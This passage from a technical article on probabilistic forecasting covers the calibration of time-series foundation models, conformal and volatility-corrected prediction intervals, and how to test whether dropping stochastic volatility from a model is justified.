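| Artificial normal noise, constant variance | 0.4–1.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

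The foundation models did well on every real dataset except patents, where all the models were badly calibrated. But the last row casts doubt on the comparison with ARIMA, which should be almost perfect on constant-variance noise. ARIMA's point forecasts for that series were the best of all, but its intervals were twice as wide as the data justified. Averaged across the four levels tested (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), correct intervals would contain 50% of outcomes and intervals twice as wide would contain about 75%. ARIMA's contained 74%, which suggests a mistake in how the study calculated them. Its intervals contained 76% of outcomes on sales and 78% on glucose, so halving their width would have brought average coverage close to the target on those datasets too.

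The foundation models' low calibration errors are still informative, but they are averages over calm and turbulent periods. The study also included no GARCH or SV model and did not test how calibration changes when the data's behaviour shifts.

Adler and colleagues also attached different output layers to the same networks. Quantiles, Student t distributions and mixtures were about equally well calibrated, while normal distributions gave intervals that were too wide, probably because rare extreme errors increase a normal distribution's standard deviation, which also widens its central intervals.

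*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a November 2026 study of 14 models, found that pooling forecast horizons hides calibration errors and changes how the models rank. Moirai-Large had the lowest error, 4.8 points, when the study pooled all horizons. When the study measured calibration separately at each horizon and for different values of the predicted quantile, Moirai-Large's error was about 12 points and it ranked joint sixth. TabPFN-TS moved from ninth to second. The gaps between the leading models are small, so these rankings mean little, but some models were poorly calibrated on any measure. For example, Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

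Part of the increase from about 5 points to 12 comes from estimation noise. After correcting for this noise, checking different predicted values added 0.6 to 2.5 points to the models' errors. The clearest examples concern the centre of the forecast more than its spread. When one model predicted congestion in Seattle, 29% of traffic speeds were above its 90% quantile because the predicted slowdowns were too extreme, a problem that a better variance model would not correct.

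The study also tested a simple recalibration that relabels the quantiles. If only 90% of past outcomes fell below a model's 95% quantile, the forecaster treats that quantile as the 90% quantile from then on. Fitting this correction to the earliest 20% of forecasts reduced the pooled calibration error on the rest by 37%, but reduced the error measured separately at each horizon by only 19%. Relabelling changes all forecasts in the same way, so it can't widen some intervals while narrowing others. Fitting the correction to randomly chosen forecasts instead reduced the pooled error by 67%, which suggests that much of the miscalibration changes over time.

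### Economic series and volatility itself

In most tests of foundation models on economic data, the training data may include the outcomes that the model later forecasts, or revised figures that nobody had at the time. To address this in MACROCAST, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar trained the model on artificial series and adjusted it every month, using data simulated or resampled from the figures published by then. They forecast 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024. The table gives RMSEs divided by those of a first-order autoregression, so values below 1 are better than the autoregression.

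| Series and horizon | MACROCAST | BVAR |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all series, one month | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| Median of all series, twelve months | 0.995 | 1.029 |
| Payroll employment, one month | 0.747 | 0.855 |
| Federal funds rate, one month | 0.863 | 1.557 |

These results don't measure the quality of the intervals, because the study scored only the median of MACROCAST's nine quantiles. The benchmark BVAR has a standard prior that implies constant error variance, so it does not include SV. Some of MACROCAST's lead might disappear against a BVAR with SV, since adding SV improved the point forecasts of Clark's BVARs. The test also leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020, when the treatment of variance mattered most.

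MACROCAST's intervals are worth checking because its monthly adjustment could weaken the response to volatility that the model learned from the earlier artificial series. Of the 2,100 simulated datasets used for each adjustment, 1,200 come from models with constant error variance. The other 900 splice together blocks of real data, which preserve changes in volatility within each block.

Financial data allow a more direct test because volatility is almost observable. Realised variance is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day, and its square root is realised volatility. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared nine foundation models with eight econometric models in forecasting realised volatility for 50 shares, currencies and futures. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, regresses log volatility on its averages over the last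 day, week and month.

Brini scored the variance forecasts with a loss that depends on the ratio of realised to forecast variance, r:

loss = r − log r − 1

Forecasting half the realised variance gives a loss of 0.31 and forecasting double gives 0.19, so low forecasts are penalised more heavily. Six of the nine foundation models failed to beat Log-HAR at any horizon. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest, beat it at all three horizons (one day, one week and one month ahead), and its loss was only 1.1–1.6% lower. One day ahead, the foundation models' average losses ranged from 1.6% below Log-HAR's to 54% above it.

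Even the small advantage of Tiny Time Mixers came mostly from the average level of its forecasts. When Brini adjusted every model's level, the advantage disappeared at the daily and weekly horizons. An equal-weight average of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR did as well as the best single model, because the two models' errors differed.

A pretrained network can therefore forecast variance about as well as a good specialised regression, but so far not much better. Brini did not test GARCH or SV, and scored the variance forecasts rather than intervals for returns. The models also used up to 1,000 days of accurate volatility measurements, and no equivalent measurements exist for quarterly GDP.

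### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction works with any forecasting model, neural or not. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, describe the basic version, which has four steps:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Forecast another part and record the absolute size of each error.
3. Sort the errors. With 99 errors and a 90% interval, take the 90th smallest.
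4. Extend the interval that far on either side of every new forecast.

If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old one. This holds even if the errors aren't normal and the model is poor, provided that the order of the errors carries no information. Changing variance breaks that condition. If the standard deviation is 1 in half the periods and 3 in the other half, the method converges to the fixed interval of ±3.85 calculated earlier, which covers only 80% of outcomes in turbulent periods.

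Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the interval after each outcome. If α is the target miss rate, the method builds each interval with a working miss rate α_t and updates it as follows:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval slightly. Each success raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

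Adding up the updates over T periods gives

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT)

The working rate α_t can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, so long-run average coverage is correct for any series and any forecasting model.

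The guarantee is weak in short samples. With γ = 0.005, the gap between the actual and intended miss rates over T periods can be as large as 181/T. For 200 quarters that limit is about 90 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful, and guaranteeing coverage within one point would take about 18,000 periods. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the limit for 200 quarters to 9.5 points but makes the intervals more erratic. The actual gap is usually much smaller than these limits.

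The guarantee also doesn't apply to calm and turbulent periods separately. After an abrupt change, such methods produce intervals that first miss too many outcomes and then cover too many to compensate, as Sun and Yu point out. One reason is that the update doesn't depend on the size of a miss. Suppose the calibration errors come from a long calm spell with a standard deviation of 1. An error of 3 then widens the 90% half-width from 1.64 to 1.67, as would an error of 30. In the earlier GARCH example, an error of 3 widened it to 2.21. If the standard deviation stayed at 3 for 20 periods, the adaptive half-width would reach only about 1.9, while the correct value is 4.9. The adjustment is faster if the forecaster also adds new errors to the calibration set.

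Sun and Yu's own method keeps a separate set of past errors for each regime, such as day and night in electricity demand, and uses a second model to predict which regime comes next. If that prediction is right, the interval can change width before the first large error. The long-run guarantee holds even if the prediction is wrong, but it applies only to average coverage. The method also needs enough past errors from every regime, which is a problem when volatile periods are rare.

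### Adding a volatility model to a learned forecast

*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) combines the two approaches, starting from a foundation model's forecasts. On rental data from a Washington bike-sharing scheme, the 80% intervals of three such models looked accurate on average, but their coverage fell below 60% in some periods. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks.

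The correction keeps the model's central forecast, f_t, and summarises the spread of its quantiles as a standard deviation, σ̂_t. It then divides each past error by σ̂_t and fits a GARCH-type model to the results, which forecasts their standard deviation, s_t. The corrected interval runs between

f_t + σ̂_t s_t q_low and f_t + σ̂_t s_t q_high

where q_low and q_high are quantiles of an estimated error distribution. If the foundation model already tracks the error variance well, s_t stays close to 1. If its recent errors have been larger than its own quantiles implied, s_t rises and widens the interval.

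Cho and Matteson tested the method on four series with three foundation models (versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM). They calculated coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and measured its typical distance from 80%. The table shows their results averaged over the three models, in percentage points.

| Series | Uncorrected, 1–4 steps ahead | Adaptive conformal, 1–4 steps | Volatility-corrected, 1–4 steps | Uncorrected, 9–16 steps | Volatility-corrected, 9–16 steps |
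|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.8 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 10.1 | 19.5 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| New York electricity demand | 8.8 | 15.5 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 8.1 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Coverage over 100 forecasts varies by chance, so even perfect intervals with independent misses would differ from their target coverage by about 4 percentage points. At short horizons, the corrected intervals do almost as well.

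Adaptive conformal inference gave worse local coverage than no correction. Its average coverage at these horizons was between 77% and 81%, close to the 78% to 82% of the volatility-corrected intervals, so average coverage would not have revealed the difference in local coverage. The conformal method may have done poorly because an interval based on plain absolute errors ignores changes in the width of the foundation model's own intervals. Cho and Matteson tried other learning rates, but none consistently brought the method close to theirs.

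They also prove that, after a very large jump in volatility, GARCH gets closer to the correct width at the next step than quantile tracking, a related conformal method that moves the width by a fixed amount after each miss. GARCH still corrects the width only partly. If its coefficient on the squared error is 0.1 and the first error is as large as the new standard deviation, its next estimate of the standard deviation is about √0.1, or 32%, of the correct value.

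The benefit shrinks at longer horizons because GARCH forecasts return to their long-run level. Nine to sixteen steps ahead, there was no gain for nitrogen dioxide, and adaptive conformal inference became competitive for 95% intervals on the Colorado River. Cho and Matteson compared coverage and median width, not interval scores, so the size of the overall improvement is uncertain. With Chronos, the corrected intervals one to four steps ahead were 6% wider than the originals for bike rentals and 11% narrower for the river.

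### What an explicit variance model still offers

None of these studies compares learned or recalibrated intervals with those from an SV model. They show that networks can produce reasonable intervals, but not that networks can replace SV for economic or population series. The volatility-corrected intervals suggest that an explicit variance equation can still add information to a foundation model's forecasts.

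Explicit variance models have an advantage on short series. The basic conformal method needs at least 99 past errors to give a finite 99% interval. An SV model can produce one from 50 observations, although the interval's width then depends heavily on the prior and the assumed error distribution. A foundation model makes up for a short history by drawing on other series, which helps if the new series behaves like them. Economic and financial data make up a small part of most foundation models' training data, about 1% at most where Brini could calculate the share.

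Explicit models also produce complete future paths. Suppose the error in each of the next four quarters' growth has a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval for the sum of the errors is ±3.3 if they are independent and ±6.6 if they are perfectly correlated. The four quarterly intervals are the same in both cases, so a network's separate quantiles for each quarter don't distinguish the two cases. An SV model simulates all the quarters together, so it can give an interval for annual growth or for the highest unemployment rate of the next two years.

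Some networks can simulate paths too. DeepAR draws a value, feeds it back as an input and repeats. Foundation models that forecast a limited number of steps at a time can do something similar. Adler and colleagues found that feeding back random draws gave better-calibrated long forecasts than feeding back a fixed set of quantiles, but both methods gave intervals that were too narrow. The November 2026 calibration study tested each horizon separately, so it doesn't show whether the models' joint paths are realistic.

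In an SV model, the forecaster can change the current log-volatility directly, for example to see what the interval would look like if errors became as large as in the 1970s. The model also estimates past volatility and the uncertainty around it, which economists can use to study events such as the Great Moderation. A foundation model has no single parameter that represents volatility. Researchers, including Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (cited by Carriero and colleagues), have started to develop scenario analysis for these models.

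Learned intervals are most attractive when data are plentiful and the error variance depends on many things, such as season, time of day and recent demand. They would also let a retailer with thousands of products avoid running a separate sampler for each. But flexibility does not guarantee better intervals. NeuralTFR, for example, had no clear interval-score advantage in low-fertility populations.

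A forecaster can also recalibrate an SV model by dividing its past forecast errors by the standard deviations it predicted, then using the conformal quantile of those ratios to scale its intervals. This corrects the intervals' average width while still letting them widen and narrow with the estimated volatility.

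## What must an ablation report before the variance component is dropped?

Stochastic volatility adds an unknown for every period and slows estimation, so forecasters may reasonably ask whether to keep it. They often refit the model without it and, if the RMSE hardly changes, conclude that they can drop it.

Dropping the variance component is sound if people use only the central forecast, or if the interval scores are just as good without it. It can be a mistake when a decision depends on a range, a tail or the probability of crossing a threshold. These all depend on σ_t, which can be badly wrong while the RMSE stays the same.

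### A decision that depends on the variance

Suppose a city forecasts its tax revenue every quarter. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1 million in calm quarters and $3 million in turbulent ones, and half the quarters are turbulent. If revenue falls more than $4 million short of the forecast, the city needs an emergency loan that costs it $100,000. It can avoid this cost by arranging a credit line in advance for $5,000, which is worthwhile if the probability of such a shortfall exceeds 5%.

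| | Calm quarter | Turbulent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shortfall, correct variance | 0.003% | 9.1% |
| Probability of the shortfall, constant variance | 3.7% | 3.7% |

With the constant-variance model, the city never arranges the credit line, and shortfalls cost it an average of $4,560 a quarter. With the correct variances, it arranges the line only in turbulent quarters and pays an average of $2,500. Both models make the same point forecasts, so both have an RMSE of $2.24 million. A fixed fat-tailed distribution would not help, because it would put the probability at 4.6% in every quarter, still below 5%.

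If the credit line cost more than about $9,100, the city would not buy it under either model, so the simpler model would be enough for this decision.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The two versions of the model should have the same predictors, lags, data and coefficient priors, and differ only in the variance equation. In Chan's comparison of large VARs with 15 series, differences in the priors accounted for the whole advantage of separate volatilities over a common one.

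The forecaster should refit the model with and without stochastic volatility at every forecast date, using only the data available then. Switching off stochastic volatility in an already fitted model is not enough, because the coefficients still reflect the weights that stochastic volatility gave to past observations.

Refitting can also move the centre of the forecast. To isolate the effect of the variance, the forecaster can add a third version that keeps the full model's centre but uses constant-variance errors. Clark and colleagues did something similar when they compared error models around the same survey forecasts.

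For each horizon, the study should report the RMSE, the interval score, the log score or CRPS, and the intervals' coverage and average width. An average over horizons would have hidden the main result of Diebold and colleagues' study, where stochastic volatility improved density forecasts one quarter ahead but worsened them two years ahead.

### Splitting calm periods from turbulent ones

The ablation also needs to report coverage and scores separately by level of volatility. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that selecting the quarters in which something extreme happened can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. In one of its simulations, an ideal forecast had a CRPS of 0.46 over all outcomes, while a forecast centred 2.5 units too high had a CRPS of 2.05. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast scored better, with 0.79 against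 0.96 for the ideal forecast.

The same thing happened with US data from 1985 to mid-2011. Lerch and colleagues compared a constant-variance autoregression with one that had SV and drifting coefficients. The table gives their results for GDP growth one quarter ahead, where higher log scores are better.

| Measure | Constant variance | SV and drifting coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all quarters | 0.330 | 0.292 |
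| CRPS, quarters with growth below 0.1% | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| Log score, all quarters | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| Log score, quarters with growth below 0.1% | −1.63 | −2.02 |

The SV model did better over the whole period but worse in the weakest tenth of quarters. Judging forecasters only on those quarters would reward them for predicting a slump every time. Someone who cares mainly about slumps can instead use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which scores every quarter but compares the forecast with the outcome only over the range of interest. When that range was growth below 0.1%, the SV model again scored better, with 0.052 against 0.062 (lower is better).

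A quarter could count as turbulent if the average absolute error over the previous eight quarters was above the median of that average up to then. This definition follows the earlier rule of using only information from before the forecast. The forecaster should choose the definition before seeing the scores and use the same one for both models.

### Testing the difference in scores

One model always scores better in a finite sample, so the study also needs a test. Let d_t be the difference between the two models' scores for the same outcome, with positive values favouring the full model. Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed dividing the average difference by its standard error:

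DM = d̄/√(V/n), where V = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + … + γ_{k−1})

Here n is the number of forecasts, k is the horizon, and γ_j is the covariance between score differences j periods apart. The covariances account for the overlap between forecasts made more than one step ahead. In large samples, we reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In small samples the test can reject too often. A standard correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies the statistic by

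√[(n + 1 − 2k + k(k − 1)/n)/n]

and, as *ForeComp* (2026) explains, compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 40 forecasts made eight quarters ahead, the factor is 0.81. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) describes another remedy, which also allows for the uncertainty in V. If V comes from the m lowest frequencies of the score differences, the statistic follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With m = 4, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.31.

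*Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Amisano and Giacomini, 2005) presents a version of the test for log scores that is valid for Bayesian forecasts and for nested models. An ablation compares nested models, since SV becomes constant variance when τ is zero. The test can also give more weight to some outcomes, such as those in the tails, but equal weights are better here because multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

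The test can also show when the gain occurs. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, points out that the statistic comes from a regression of d_t on a constant, so the forecaster can add another variable:

d_t = a + b x_t + error

If x_t is 1 in turbulent periods and 0 in calm ones, a is the average gain in calm periods and a + b is the average gain in turbulent ones. Diebold suggests a business-cycle chronology as the added variable. But economists date recessions afterwards, so volatility measured at the forecast date is safer for an ablation.

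Diebold also objects to using such tests to choose between models. They were designed to compare forecasts, and methods that use the full sample, such as the marginal likelihood, make better use of the data. This is a good reason to report the marginal likelihood as well, but it measures only one-step forecasts, so published long-range intervals still have to be tested at long range.

### How many forecasts does it take?

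The standard error of a coverage rate p from n independent forecasts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Telling 89% coverage from 90% at two standard errors therefore takes

n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (2/0.01)² = 3,600

forecasts, or 900 years of quarterly data. In the turbulent half of the two-variance example, where the constant-variance interval covers 78% of outcomes, about 50 forecasts are enough. Calm periods are even more revealing. A correct 90% interval has only a 4% chance of going 30 forecasts without a miss, whereas the constant-variance interval almost always does.

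Detecting a difference takes fewer forecasts with scores than with average coverage. The next table compares constant and correct variances in the same example, for independent one-step forecasts. When the true difference is two standard errors, a test detects it only about half the time, so the last column gives the number of forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detection.

| Score | Average gain from the correct variance | Forecasts for two standard errors | Forecasts for an 80% chance of detection |
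|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.26 | 21 | 41 |
| CRPS | 0.08 | 22 | 43 |
| Interval score | 2.30 | 32 | 62 |

CRPS detects the difference about as quickly as the log score, even though CRPS improves by only 7%. Both models are scored on the same outcomes, so most of the variation in their scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Real gains are often smaller. If the true standard deviation falls by a sixth and the forecaster keeps using the old one, the loss in log score is 0.03 per forecast, and a study needs about 420 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few economic studies have that many. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares inflation forecasts, has 204 to 208, and *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) has 36 to 42 at each horizon.

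With samples this small, a useful component can fail a significance test. If score differences vary as much as in the example, 40 forecasts give the average log-score difference a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.18. Even if the estimated difference were zero, the interval would include a loss of about 0.18 from dropping the component, twice the 0.09 gain from SV for output growth in Diebold and colleagues' study. The forecaster should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and drop the component only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

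### Overlapping forecasts, pooled series and extreme quarters

Overlap between forecasts reduces the evidence further. Suppose the score differences for forecasts four quarters ahead have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three quarters apart. V is then four times the ordinary variance, and 80 forecasts provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

Pooling many series doesn't solve the problem, because a recession or a pandemic affects most of them at once. If the score differences of any two of the N series have a correlation of ρ in each period, the effective sample size is the total number of forecasts divided by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With 20 series, 80 quarters and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,600 forecasts are equivalent to about 240 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of series would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent series.

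Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, developed tests that allow for this dependence. One checks whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average over all series. Another checks whether they are equally accurate within each of several groups, so that a gain in one group cannot offset a loss in another. A simpler approach is to average the score differences across series for each date and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the averages. For CRPS and the interval score, the forecaster should first put the series on a common scale, or the most volatile ones will dominate.

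A single extreme quarter can also decide a comparison of log scores. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 for 79 quarters, and one model uses 1 while the other uses 1.5. The correct model's expected lead after those quarters is about 10 points. If the error in the eightieth quarter is 6.5, the correct model loses 11 points to the other and falls behind. On CRPS, its expected lead would be 2.2 and it would lose only 0.3 in the eightieth quarter, so it would stay ahead.

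The Diebold–Mariano test offers some protection, because a quarter that accounts for nearly all of the average difference also inflates the standard error. For one-step forecasts, the statistic then stays close to 1 or −1. The forecaster can report the result with and without that quarter but should not simply delete it, since that again selects periods by their outcomes.

A chart of the cumulative score difference shows whether the gain was steady or came all at once. *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol* includes one for an exchange-rate model with and without stochastic volatility (SV). The two versions had similar intervals at the beginning and end of the period shown, and the version with SV scored better in the calm years before the financial crisis and during the crisis.

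### A published ablation with option prices

*Forecasting implied volatility surface with generative diffusion models* (Jin and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example where the point error and the intervals support different conclusions. The paper's neural network forecasts the next day's implied volatilities for options on the S&P 500 share index. An implied volatility is the volatility that would explain an option's market price. For each day, the network generates 100 possible sets of values, and their 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval.

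The network has no variance equation and learns the spread of its forecasts from its inputs, so the ablation removes one input at a time and retrains the network. The table shows the average percentage error over all options and, for one-month options, the share of outcomes outside the 90% intervals, which should be 10%. An option's strike is the price at which its owner can buy or sell the index.

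| Input removed | Average error | Misses, strike equal to the index | Misses, strike below the index | Misses, strike above the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.003% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Recent returns | 3.010% | 13.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Recent squared returns | 3.015% | 14.7% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Change in the VIX volatility index | 2.949% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| All three | 3.215% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |

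Removing recent returns raised the average error by 0.007 percentage points, far less than the 0.055-point standard deviation between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The average error therefore gives little reason to keep recent returns, but without them the miss rate at the index level rose to between 12.6% and 13.7%, depending on the option's maturity. With 696 test days, a correct interval's miss rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, or more if misses cluster.

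Jin and Agarwal conclude that returns and squared returns help keep these intervals from being too narrow, but the rest of the table makes this less clear. Removing either input also increased the misses at other strikes, where the original intervals were too wide, and so brought their coverage closer to 90%. Removing all three inputs together left the miss rates close to those of the full model. An interval score would show whether the intervals became better or worse overall, but the study reports Diebold–Mariano tests only for point errors, and only against competing models.

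The last row also shows that removing one component at a time can understate a component's importance. Removing any one of the three inputs had little effect on point accuracy, but removing all three raised the error by 7%, probably because they contain overlapping information. Similarly, removing SV from a model with drifting coefficients or an outlier term may look harmless because the other component captures some of the variation that SV had captured. The forecaster should then also test the model with both removed.

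### An ablation of SV that found no gain

In most of the published ablations described so far, SV improved density forecasts, at least at short horizons. *What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) is an exception. It forecasts the inflation-adjusted price of European emission permits from December 2018 to September 2023, using BVARs with and without SV. It scores the forecasts with versions of CRPS that emphasise the centre or one tail of the distribution, and lower scores are better.

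| Months ahead | Centre: constant → SV | Left tail: constant → SV | Right tail: constant → SV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 → 0.712 | 1.270 → 1.278 | 1.286 → 1.237 |
| 6 | 1.670 → 1.701 | 2.303 → 2.506 | 3.111 → 3.036 |
| 12 | 2.454 → 2.587 | 3.007 → 3.289 | 5.015 → 5.090 |

SV helped slightly one month ahead, but a year ahead it made the score 5% worse at the centre and 9% worse in the left tail. This is a better argument for dropping SV than an unchanged RMSE, because it uses the whole distribution. The evidence is still limited, since 58 months contain fewer than five separate 12-month periods and the study's main text reports no test of the difference between the two versions. The models also largely missed the sharp price rise in 2021 and 2022, so the scores partly reflect forecasts that were centred too low.

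In the same study, the result was different for the emissions that companies report each year. SV cut the RMSE 12 months ahead by 18% but improved the CRPS at the centre by only 0.3%. The figures are hard to reconcile, since a more accurate centre also improves CRPS. A forecaster would have kept SV for emissions based on the RMSE alone, but would have seen almost no reason to based on CRPS alone.
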